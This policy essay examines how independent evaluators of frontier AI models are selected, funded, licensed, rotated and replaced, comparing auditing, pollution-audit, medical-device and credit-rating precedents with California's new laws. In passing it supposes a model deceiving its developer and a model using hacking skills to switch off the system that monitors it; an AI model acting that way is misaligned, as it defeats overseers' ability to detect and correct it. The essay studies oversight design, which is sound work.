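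Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted that its staff had sold fraudulent tax shelters, which had helped rich clients evade billions of dollars in tax. In August 2005 the Justice Department charged the firm but agreed to drop the charge if it paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and met other conditions. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent employees and even affect the national economy.

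The KPMG case gives only limited support to the common claim that an auditor can become too important to prosecute. Justice Department policy already told prosecutors to consider the harm to innocent employees and shareholders in any corporate case, however many competitors the company had. Three years after Andersen's collapse, it is reasonable to infer that they also feared leaving only three large firms. KPMG, however, didn't act as if it were safe from prosecution. A federal judge found in 2006 that, under pressure from prosecutors, it had stopped paying the legal fees of employees under investigation because it was desperate to avoid an indictment.

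We also can't tell whether the 2005 settlement made KPMG less careful. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect, but that misconduct might have happened even if the firm had been convicted in 2005.

### Could an AI evaluator's staff simply start again?

Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide, while METR and Irregular each have fewer than 50. If METR closed, its researchers could form a new organisation within weeks. Something like this happened to parts of Andersen. Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, studied 407 former Andersen clients and found that companies for which a change would have been costly tended to follow their old audit team to its new firm. A regulator should therefore be less afraid of closing an AI evaluator than prosecutors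 were of closing KPMG.

But the staff can't take everything with them. The old organisation may own its tests, and developers would have to sign new agreements on access and confidentiality. Government security clearances might not carry over. Developers could also hire the best researchers before a new evaluator could afford to pay them. Irregular's investors would lose their investment in the old company and might not fund the next one.

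If the whole team re-forms, closing the evaluator also becomes a weaker punishment. The certifier in Strausz's model refuses bribes because it would lose all its future profits if caught. Investors in a closed evaluator lose those profits, but researchers who find new jobs on the same team lose much less. The people who wrote a careless report might also write the next one. To deter them, a regulator would have to act against individuals as well as their employer.

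OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they continue to work with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, but this doesn't show whether Irregular was indispensable. They may have had no other tester who could run the same tests, but they may also have thought that the fault was an honest mistake, that Irregular had fixed it and that they shared the blame. Switching would have meant teaching a new tester, with no guarantee of better security.

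METR would probably be harder to replace. Besides its study of AI research at Anthropic and its embedded work there and at OpenAI, it had agreed to investigate the hacking incidents for at least eight weeks. That investigation was separate from the study, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A serious scandal at METR would cast doubt on all of this work at once. Developers could still operate, however, because the law doesn't require them to have METR's approval. If it did, the government would have much more reason to hesitate before closing METR.

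### Europe's queue for medical certificates

METR's list of projects also shows how quickly a small evaluator can fill its time, and waiting times grow much faster than workloads. If requests arrive at random and assessments vary in length, a standard formula for a single evaluator gives an average wait of u/(1 − u) times the average length of an assessment, where u is the share of time the evaluator is busy. If an assessment takes a month on average, the average wait is one month when the evaluator is busy half the time, four months at 80 per cent and nine months at 90 per cent.

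If two evaluators serve separate developers and are each busy 80 per cent of the time, both have a four-month wait. If developers can go to whichever is free first, the wait falls to under two months. One firm with two teams would have the same shorter wait. So a bottleneck is a reason to want spare capacity and to let evaluators work for any developer, but not in itself a reason to want more firms.

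A severe queue of this kind formed in the European Union after it tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017. Notified bodies, mostly private organisations approved by national authorities, check riskier devices before manufacturers can sell them. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body. The new regulation, which followed a scandal over faulty breast implants, demanded better clinical evidence and required every notified body to reapply for approval.

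In 2017, nearly 60 notified bodies for medical devices operated under the old rules. The first approval under the new rules came in January 2019, more than a year after bodies could start applying. Only about 20 had approval when the rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The number rose to 36 by the end of 2022 and about 50 by the end of 2024.

Manufacturers meanwhile needed new certificates for devices already in use. The European Commission reported in January 2023 that about 22,800 old certificates had expired or would expire between 2022 and May 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They estimated they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the number expiring. Getting a certificate commonly took more than a year.

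Hospitals risked losing devices they depended on, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for meeting its safety rules to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the others. Manufacturers had contributed to the delay by applying late or with incomplete documents, but the shortage of assessors still forced legislators to choose between postponing the rules and keeping useful products off the market.

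The main problem was that the new rules created more work just as each notified body had to qualify again. Market concentration doesn't explain it. If the 36 bodies had been equal in size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have been only 278, far below the American threshold. The real figure was higher because some bodies were much larger than others.

AI evaluators would face perhaps a few dozen important models a year, all from a handful of developers, compared with tens of thousands of medical certificates. But a developer may want its results in days, and if several release models in the same month, their requests can overwhelm the few people who know how to do the hardest tests. A government under pressure from developers might then waive the tests, much as the EU postponed its rules, or accept hurried ones like those Lahav described.

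The European experience also weakens the argument that a small evaluator's staff could start again. Today they could do so in weeks, because nobody needs a licence to evaluate a frontier model. But if a new evaluator had to wait more than a year for approval, as the first notified bodies did, its researchers might find other jobs before they could legally resume work.

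## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

European manufacturers choose the notified body that certifies their medical devices and pay its fee. A government could change who chooses without changing who pays, or the reverse, and the same is true for AI developers. The table applies to developers that can't refuse to be evaluated.

| Who chooses | Who pays | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
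| Developer | Developer | A strict evaluator can lose its fee and its next job |
| Developer | A pool or donors | A strict evaluator can lose its next job |
| Public body | Developer | The developer can dispute the bill or offer the evaluator other business |
| Public body | A pool or the public budget | The public body can choose badly, and the money can run short |
| The state uses its own staff | The public budget | Politicians can interfere or cut the budget |

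Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. Suppose an evaluator expects $2 million in future profit if a developer uses it again, and a harsh report lowers the chance of that from 90 to 30 per cent. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $1.2 million in expected profit. If a pool pays but the developer still chooses, the loss is the same, because the pool pays whichever evaluator the developer chooses. If a public body assigns evaluators regardless of their past findings and the fee is fixed in advance, a harsh report costs the evaluator nothing, even if the developer pays. METR charges no fee, but a developer that chooses its own evaluators could still deny it access after a harsh report.

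### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both who chooses the evaluator and who pays it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

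Under the existing rules, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants and reported to the regulator. The state certified the auditors, limited how many factories each team could audit and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Factories that stayed under the existing rules paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

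The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half for new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the study funded, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
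3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories that had kept the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have preferred readings that were low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious.

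Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them, so a switch to better auditors can't explain the change.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because water pollution fell. A few extremely dirty factories increase that estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters.

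The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, so every factory under the new rules got all four. The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher pay and still invented their readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business, despite the back-checks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking measurements.

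Some separate evidence supports the bonus. Under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus began. But in the second year, every group with the other three parts also had the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors may not stay honest when clients choose and pay them, even if the auditors are certified and could lose their certification. It also shows that the same auditors can become much more honest under different rules, though the details of the experiment are harder to copy.

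Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a factory that didn't submit one. But around 30 per cent of the factories in the study filed no report in a typical year, under either set of rules. A frontier developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could currently decline the evaluation. Assigning evaluators would therefore require a law obliging developers to admit them and give them access to documents and staff. An AI evaluator learns little without the developer's cooperation, whereas a pollution auditor can measure a chimney's emissions without much help.

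Random assignment is also harder when there are few clients and evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two evaluators can do a particular AI test, a developer knows that one of them will get the assignment and can offer both jobs or other business in advance. Random assignment would need strict limits on such offers.

Back-checks would also have to be more frequent. If five evaluators did 30 assessments a year between them, repeating 20 per cent would mean six back-checks, or about one per evaluator. A single disagreement wouldn't show whether an evaluator was careless or unlucky. The regulator would probably have to repeat most of the important tests, which it could afford only because there are so few of them.

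The bonus is the hardest part to copy because it depends on checking the auditors' accuracy. Gujarat's back-checkers did this by measuring the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. An AI regulator could similarly rerun a fixed set of hacking tasks on the same version of the model, but it has no way to measure whether a risk report's conclusion is justified.

Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a back-checker could even discourage original findings. Suppose an evaluator sees signs that a model is deceiving its developer and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the problem is real. If it is real, a back-checker using standard tests has a 40 per cent chance of noticing it. The back-checker would therefore confirm the finding only 28 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who wanted the bonus would leave it out. Flat pay is safer for this kind of work. The regulator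 could instead check whether the evaluator had examined the evidence it cited.

### A fund paid for by developers

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors, instead of leaving this to individual developers. The leading AI companies would pay into the fund, and philanthropists could add money. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

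Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Six companies would then raise $60 million to $300 million. Even the lower total is close to what METR alone raised in commitments in six months of 2026.

A charge based on capital expenditure may collect little from a developer that rents its computing power. The fund could also depend heavily on one company, which would supply half the money if it paid $50 million and five others paid $10 million each. If contributions were voluntary, that company could leave after an unwelcome report and halve every evaluator's budget. A mandatory levy would remove that threat. Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding suggests that at least one developer might accept a levy, though it might still object to losing its choice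 of evaluator.

The fund would also have to cover more than salaries. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access they needed, were at most partly independent. An evaluator that pays salaries from the fund but relies on a developer's free computing credits would be in a similar position.

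### The plan to assign credit raters

After the 2008 financial crisis, American legislators tried to stop banks from choosing who rated their products. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, HousingWire reported. The amendment would have required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to create a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured product, such as a bundle of mortgages.

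The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, postponed the decision. Its section *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (US Code, 2020) gave the SEC 24 months to report on whether assignment was feasible. The SEC then had to establish a system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. The system had to prevent issuers from choosing the agency for the initial rating, but the law left the study to consider who should pay and how.

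The SEC asked for public comments by September 2011. DBRS, a smaller rating agency, replied that assigning agencies centrally was neither necessary nor appropriate, even though it might have brought DBRS work that usually went to larger rivals. The SEC's report appeared in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared central assignment with changes to an existing rule and with other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable to discuss them.

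The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013, but no assignment system followed. In July, a member of Congress complained in a speech that ratings shopping "continues to this day" (Congressional Record, 2013).

Nobody tried assignment, so this history is little evidence of whether it works. But it does show how easily the idea can be dropped once a legislature leaves it to a regulator. If an AI law left assignment to the regulator's discretion, developers who disliked it would have years to argue against it. A law that named the assigning body and set a starting date would be harder to delay.

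### Tests the state should run itself

For the most dangerous capabilities, a government could use its own evaluators. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, such as risks to national security, require access to a model's inner workings or involve sensitive information. Private evaluators under public supervision could review developers' governance and security and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers.

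Public bodies are arguably more independent than auditors whom the client selects, but slower to expand. That would be a serious problem if thousands of companies needed testing. It matters less with only a handful of frontier developers, so direct public testing is more practical.

A public body would still need many more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, it would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people for a single threat. They call this estimate rough and base it partly on the size of the American AI industry in 2024. Suppose a public body tests ten models a year for four threats each, and each test takes twelve people two months. That would require 80 full-time staff, not counting managers or test developers. The UK AI Security Institute, with just over 100 technical staff, would have little capacity left if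 it did this work.

A public evaluator doesn't depend on a developer for fees, but its government may want the developer to succeed, perhaps because it uses the developer's models or sees the company as a national asset. Direct evaluation would be much stronger if the public body had a legal right of access, which today's institutes lack, and a duty to publish as much as secrecy allowed.

### Objections to assignment

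If evaluators receive work regardless of skill, they may stop trying to improve. But a regulator can favour skilled evaluators without letting developers choose them. For example, it could give three evaluators three, two and one tickets in a lottery, based on their past accuracy. On average, the best would get half the work and the worst a sixth. This works if the regulator can recognise skill, which is easier for hacking tests than for reviews of risk reports.

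An assigned evaluator might also lack the right expertise. Gujarat's auditors were largely interchangeable, but a hacking specialist can't test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditors from which a public body appoints firms according to their expertise. In a field with only one qualified evaluator, that evaluator would be assigned every time. The developer still couldn't choose someone more lenient, but it would know in advance which evaluator to try to win over.

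Assignments also should not be too short. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as embedded evaluators do.

A developer may have a good reason to reject an evaluator, such as the evaluator's ties to a competitor, but it should have to state that reason and let the public body decide. If it could reject one of three candidates without giving a reason, it would probably reject the strictest.

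Public funding has its own risks. The advocacy groups CFA and AFR (2011) supported stronger supervision of rating agencies after the financial crisis, but noted that it depended on Congress's willingness to fund the SEC adequately. An AI evaluator that relied on a yearly budget could lose its funding after embarrassing the government or a company the government favoured. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, which would limit the damage from a cut to either. A government that hand-picked the evaluator for each case could also easily send its harshest one to a developer it disliked, which a public lottery would make difficult.

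The most serious objection to a single pool is that it replaces several conflicted payers with one powerful funder. An evaluator might have to close if it offended the pool's managers, whereas it might lose only one client by offending a developer. The managers could also neglect kinds of research they considered unimportant, and nobody else would pay for them.

The Gujarat experiment offers little reassurance on this point, because its pool lasted only two years and was created for the experiment. It seems sensible for one body to assign evaluators and another to pay them, at published rates that neither could change after seeing a report. Evaluators could also keep outside donations and use them for research that the pool would not fund, provided the donors had no stake in the developer under evaluation.

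### Rivalry without shopping

Assignment also weakens the case against having many evaluators. In the earlier shopping example, a developer that could try five evaluators had an 83 per cent chance of getting a pass for a faulty model. If a public body assigns one of the five and publishes the result, the chance is 30 per cent, and it would be the same with fifty evaluators.

Assignment also limits the harm from one lenient evaluator. Suppose one of the five passes every model and the other four still pass 30 per cent of faulty ones. A developer that can choose will go to the lenient one and always pass. With random assignment, a faulty model passes 44 per cent of the time. That is still too often, but with five evaluators instead of one, the public body can compare their records and stop using the lenient one.

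Assigning evaluators would also weaken the pressure that Barahona and colleagues found in Chile. If the government had assigned each driver to an inspection station, a second station couldn't have attracted drivers by being more lenient. The case for a local monopoly therefore depends on customers being able to choose their inspector.

Evaluators would still compete, but for the public body's approval. This competition should reward accuracy if the public body checks the evaluators' work and publishes the results. If it mainly wants cheap reports that cause no trouble, evaluators will learn to provide those.

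Strausz argues for a single certifier because dividing the work leaves each certifier with less to lose. That argument still applies, but a public body that sets the fee can compensate by raising it. Suppose four evaluators split 40 assessments a year equally and earn a profit of $200,000 per assessment. Each evaluator then has $2 million a year to lose. With eight evaluators, the profit per assessment would have to be $400,000 to keep $2 million at stake for each. This would cost another $8 million a year, plus any duplicated fixed costs.

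Developers could shop for evaluators again if they remained free to buy extra evaluations and advertise only the favorable ones. The American law on credit ratings would have covered only the initial rating of each product. An AI regulator could let developers commission any number of private evaluations, but require them to publish the assigned evaluator's findings alongside any result they advertised.

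## How many evaluators to license, and how to keep them replaceable

Before a public body can assign evaluators, it has to decide which ones qualify. California enacted two laws on this in September 2026, but neither addresses how many evaluators there should be or how large a share of the work one evaluator can have.

### What the laws require

The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop criteria that take account of applicants' methods, technical staff and independence from the developers they assess, including whether they depend on those developers for their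 operations or management. An IVO can accept payment from a developer at reasonable market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), makes anyone who audits compliance with California's AI rules register with the same agency from 2029. Registration mostly involves supplying information, so it is a much lower bar than designation. But the law has more specific rules on conflicts of interest:

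- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.
- It can't evaluate its own work, such as a system it designed or operated for the developer.
- It can't assign anyone who had an important role in the subject of the audit as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months.
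- The people doing the audit can't negotiate for a job with the developer while they work on it.

The last rule would have barred the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, if the law had been in force and had covered that kind of work. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed that provision. Licensed accounting firms can follow their profession's own code instead of these rules, so that code would govern PwC and Deloitte, which have commercial ties to Anthropic.

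SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire an IVO. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave them a reason to hire one. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This reduces developers' incentive to look for a lenient evaluator, but also their incentive to get certified.

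That could change soon. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to finish the main work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked a group of experts whether developers should have to let evaluators in. A state report published on 16 November drew on their advice and recommends mandatory, continuing evaluation by licensed IVOs. The IVOs would need sufficient access to models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

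The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that wasn't independent or expert enough, and would consider assigning evaluators itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature approves them.

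The signatories of the White House accord may hire evaluators before any of this takes effect. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law, and that one of its supporters called in September for a committee vote.

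Only Connecticut's law directly addresses the number of evaluators, and it sets a maximum of five. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless they search early and can't find any. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a developer from outside evaluation.

### Eight licences and one real choice

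The number of licences can be a poor guide to how many evaluators a particular developer can use. Suppose a state has licensed eight evaluators, and a developer needs one to test for biological risks.

| Requirement | Evaluators it excludes | Evaluators left |
|---|---|---|
| Has a licence | | 8 |
| Has expertise in biological risks | 3 | 5 |
| Does no consulting for the developer | 2 | 3 |
| Isn't embedded at a rival | 1 | 2 |
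| Hasn't reached the limit on years with this developer | 1 | 1 |

If the eight evaluators have equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,250, below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But for this developer and this test, the index is 10,000, because a single evaluator has the whole market.

Three of the exclusions are based on expertise, and the other four come from rules meant to protect independence. Each of those rules is reasonable, but together they leave a single evaluator. The developer can court that evaluator in advance, and the regulator would hesitate to suspend it, both problems that independence rules are supposed to prevent.

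Some developers would have no eligible evaluator. If each of eight evaluators independently has a one-in-eight chance of being eligible, a developer has one eligible evaluator on average, but a 34 per cent chance of having none. With five evaluators, Connecticut's maximum, the chance of having none rises to 51 per cent. The state would need to license 24 evaluators for developers to have three eligible ones on average, and even then about 4 per cent of developers would have none.

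It may be easier to change the rules than to find 16 more evaluators. In the table, the developer would have a second choice if the evaluator embedded at a rival were allowed to use a separate team. It would have a third if one of the two consultants ended its consulting contract and waited a year.

The rules could cut the number of evaluators embedded at OpenAI from four to two. METR also works inside Anthropic, so a ban on working for rivals would make it choose between the two companies. A ban on investment by rivals might exclude Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested. If METR chose Anthropic and Goodfire were excluded, only Apollo and Transluce would remain. ITPro reports that METR is doing two assessments for OpenAI, on alignment and monitoring, and neither Apollo nor Transluce has the same assignment.

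Accepting free computing could also get an evaluator excluded. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI donated, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). California's agency could fairly read SB 813 to mean that an evaluator that needs such credits depends on the developer for its operations. Unless someone else paid for the computing, that reading might exclude even a nonprofit that had refused every fee.

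### How high to set the bar

A high entry bar keeps out incompetent evaluators but can leave too few to do the work. Suppose 30 models a year need an assessment and each evaluator can do eight. With a low bar, eight evaluators qualify and together they miss 25 per cent of faulty models. With a high bar, only three qualify, and they miss 15 per cent of the faulty models they assess, but they can assess only 24 models. If developers release the other six untested, 32 per cent of faulty models get through, more than with the low bar.

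This calculation changes if the three good evaluators can hire quickly, or if models have to wait until they are tested. Waiting is safer, but legislators may not tolerate it for long, as happened with medical devices in Europe.

California's laws leave the agency plenty of room to set sensible licensing requirements. An IVO can employ experts or contract with outside ones, so a small evaluator wouldn't need a permanent specialist in every subject. The agency also has to consider existing standards and, where practicable, accept audits that already meet similar requirements. BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed the bill partly because it thought the safeguards for evaluators' competence were inadequate. It wanted California to build on national and international accreditation instead of creating its own system.

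A shared accreditation system would spare new evaluators from applying separately in every state. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. A mistake by a single accreditor could affect every state, but states could reduce that risk by keeping the power to reject evaluators it had approved.

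A regulator could also set different licensing requirements for different kinds of work. An earlier version of SB 813 distinguished audits of compliance with the law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A regulator could license many evaluators to check whether a developer had followed its published procedures, and far fewer to judge whether a model might escape its controls.

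Provisional licences would help new evaluators enter the harder category. A newcomer could work beside a fully licensed evaluator on two or three assessments and write its own conclusions, which wouldn't count officially. The agency could also give the newcomer a model with planted faults and see how many it found. This would test ability more directly than requirements for staff and years of experience, which exclude most newcomers.

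Provisional licences would also save time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that measures to delay or slow AI self-improvement must be in place within nine months. The first European medical-device bodies waited more than a year for approval. If California took as long after publishing its criteria in May 2027, no IVO could start before mid-2028.

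### Licences for particular risks

SB 813 defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model", without dividing those risks into categories. A single general licence might exclude SecureBio because it isn't expert in hacking, or admit a hacking specialist and let a developer use it for biological tests.

Under the earliest versions of the bill, applicants were to explain how they would address four areas of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or escape. A regulator could issue a separate licence for each area. With eight evaluators spread evenly, each area would have two if every evaluator qualified in one area, and four if every evaluator qualified in two.

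Separate licences for each field would also show shortages that the total number of evaluators would hide. A regulator that saw six evaluators licensed for hacking and one for biology would know to fund training or test development in biology.

The danger of licensing specialists is that nobody looks for problems that span their areas. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to switch off the system that monitors it, and the specialists in hacking and monitoring might each assume the other was checking for this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues also say in their guidelines that audits should examine incentives inside the company, which no test of a model would reveal. One evaluator should therefore be responsible for the whole assessment and have the power to bring in specialists. Leading an assessment takes a different skill from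 specialist testing and probably deserves its own licence.

### Caps on market share

A regulator could forbid any evaluator from doing more than a fixed share of the work. This only works if there are enough evaluators to do all the work without exceeding the cap. A 30 per cent cap, for example, requires at least four. If 12 models a year need a biological test and only two evaluators can do it, a 40 per cent cap lets each evaluator test four models, and the remaining four go untested even if the evaluators have staff available.

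The European Union chose a gentler rule for credit ratings. A borrower that hires two or more agencies must consider using at least one with no more than 10 per cent of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't use one. The rule doesn't force anyone to hire an inferior agency, but it hasn't changed much, since three agencies still dominate the European market.

For AI evaluators, a high market share would be more useful as a trigger for public spending. If one evaluator did over half the work in a risk area for two years, the regulator could pay a second to develop its own tests and reserve a few assignments for it. The first could keep taking any work the second wasn't ready to do.

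A cap on one client's share of an evaluator's income would stop new evaluators from starting if it applied immediately, because an evaluator with its first contract gets all its fees from one developer. The 15 per cent rules for accountants avoid this by applying only after two or three years. An AI regulator could do the same, or exempt new evaluators for three years if a second evaluator checked their reports.

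### Rotation

Rotation requires a developer to change evaluators after a fixed period. An evaluator in its last year with a developer loses less future income by publishing a harsh report. It also knows that its successor may find anything it missed.

European Union law generally limits an audit firm to ten consecutive years with a listed company, bank or insurer. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if it uses joint auditors. After that, the firm can't audit the same company for four years. Many companies have changed auditors as a result, but the largest have mostly moved from one of the four big firms to another, so rotation hasn't done much to reduce concentration.

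In *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015), Gerakos and Syverson estimated how much American companies would lose if they had to rotate auditors, or if one of the four big audit firms closed. They inferred how much companies valued particular auditors from the companies' choices and the fees they paid. Both losses exceeded a billion dollars, and the loss from rotation was larger. Rotation eventually forces every company to change auditors, whereas a closure affects only the clients of the firm that closes. The estimates leave out any benefit to investors from having a new auditor examine the accounts.

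Frequent rotation is expensive in AI evaluation, as it is in auditing, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Suppose an evaluator spends $1.5 million in its first year with a developer and $1 million in each later year, the same figures as in the earlier audit example.

| How often the evaluator changes | Cost over ten years | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $10.5m | |
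| Every five years | $11m | 5% |
| Every two years | $12.5m | 19% |

The money may matter less than the evaluator's inexperience. If evaluators changed every two years, a developer's evaluator would be in its first year half the time and might miss problems that a team that knew the developer better would find.

A ten-year limit would be cheaper but would have no effect for a long time. OpenAI's outside testing dates from the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, so the limit wouldn't remove any of its evaluators before 2033. Five years seems more reasonable for an organisation, but only where at least two qualified replacements exist. With only one replacement, the two evaluators would swap places, and each would know who would check its work.

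Where replacement evaluators are scarce, the regulator could rotate people instead of organisations. European auditing rules also bar partners from leading the same company's audit for more than seven years in a row. An evaluator could similarly replace the head of its team at a developer every two or three years while keeping its access and records. This would weaken personal loyalties, but the evaluator would still want to keep the client.

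### A second evaluator

Two organisations can carry out a joint evaluation, sharing the work and signing the same report, or one can carry out a second evaluation and reach its own conclusion. Second evaluations are better at revealing disagreement, provided the two organisations use different methods. A joint evaluation takes less work, but one partner may defer to the other.

In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed compulsory joint audits for most of the largest listed companies, with at least one of the two firms from outside the big four. It wanted to give smaller firms experience with large clients, which otherwise wouldn't hire them. The government later preferred a milder version, in which a smaller firm would audit part of the company, so there is no British evidence on whether the original proposal would have worked. France has long required joint audits for large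 groups, and smaller firms have a larger share of that market there than in Britain. This fits the authority's argument, but the two countries also differ in other ways.

In AI evaluation, the main benefit of a second evaluator might be that it already knows the developer. Suppose each developer has a lead evaluator and a deputy. The deputy has its own access, reads the lead's evidence, repeats a few tests and writes a short separate opinion. If this takes a quarter as much work as the lead's assessment, 30 assessments require as much work as 37.5 full ones, compared with 60 if the deputy repeated everything. The deputy could take over within weeks if the lead closed or lost its licence, and it would be an obvious successor when the lead had to rotate off.

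One of the November recommendations could discourage developers from buying a second evaluation. It would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. If the surcharge were 10 per cent, a developer would pay an extra $100,000 for one $1 million evaluation and $200,000 for two. A developer that used only METR, which charges nothing, would pay no surcharge. It would be better to base the charge on a developer's size, so that a second evaluation didn't increase it.

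### When an evaluator closes or loses its licence

The remaining evaluators can absorb a closed evaluator's work only if they normally have time to spare. Suppose N evaluators of equal size are each busy for a share u of their time. If one closes, the others can do all its work only if

u ≤ (N − 1)/N

For two evaluators to be able to cover for each other, each can normally be busy at most 50 per cent of the time. The limit rises to 67 per cent with three evaluators, 80 per cent with five and 88 per cent with eight. These limits apply only to evaluators that can do the same job for the same developers, so a regulator should calculate them separately for each risk area. Where an area has only two specialists, the regulator may have to pay both to keep staff available.

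SB 813 lists reasons for suspending an IVO, including poor documentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Irregular's unsealed test environments might well have counted as a cybersecurity lapse. SB 813 leaves the procedure to the agency and doesn't say what happens to the evaluator's clients. Under AB 1405, the agency must give a registered auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest its removal. This process is fair to an auditor accused of missing paperwork, but too slow if its tests are attacking real companies. The agency would need a way to stop dangerous work the same day and decide about the licence later.

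The regulator could also suspend only part of a licence. An evaluator that mishandled hacking tests might continue to review risk reports, and one with a conflict of interest with one developer could keep working for the others. If full suspension were the only penalty, the regulator would probably use it too rarely.

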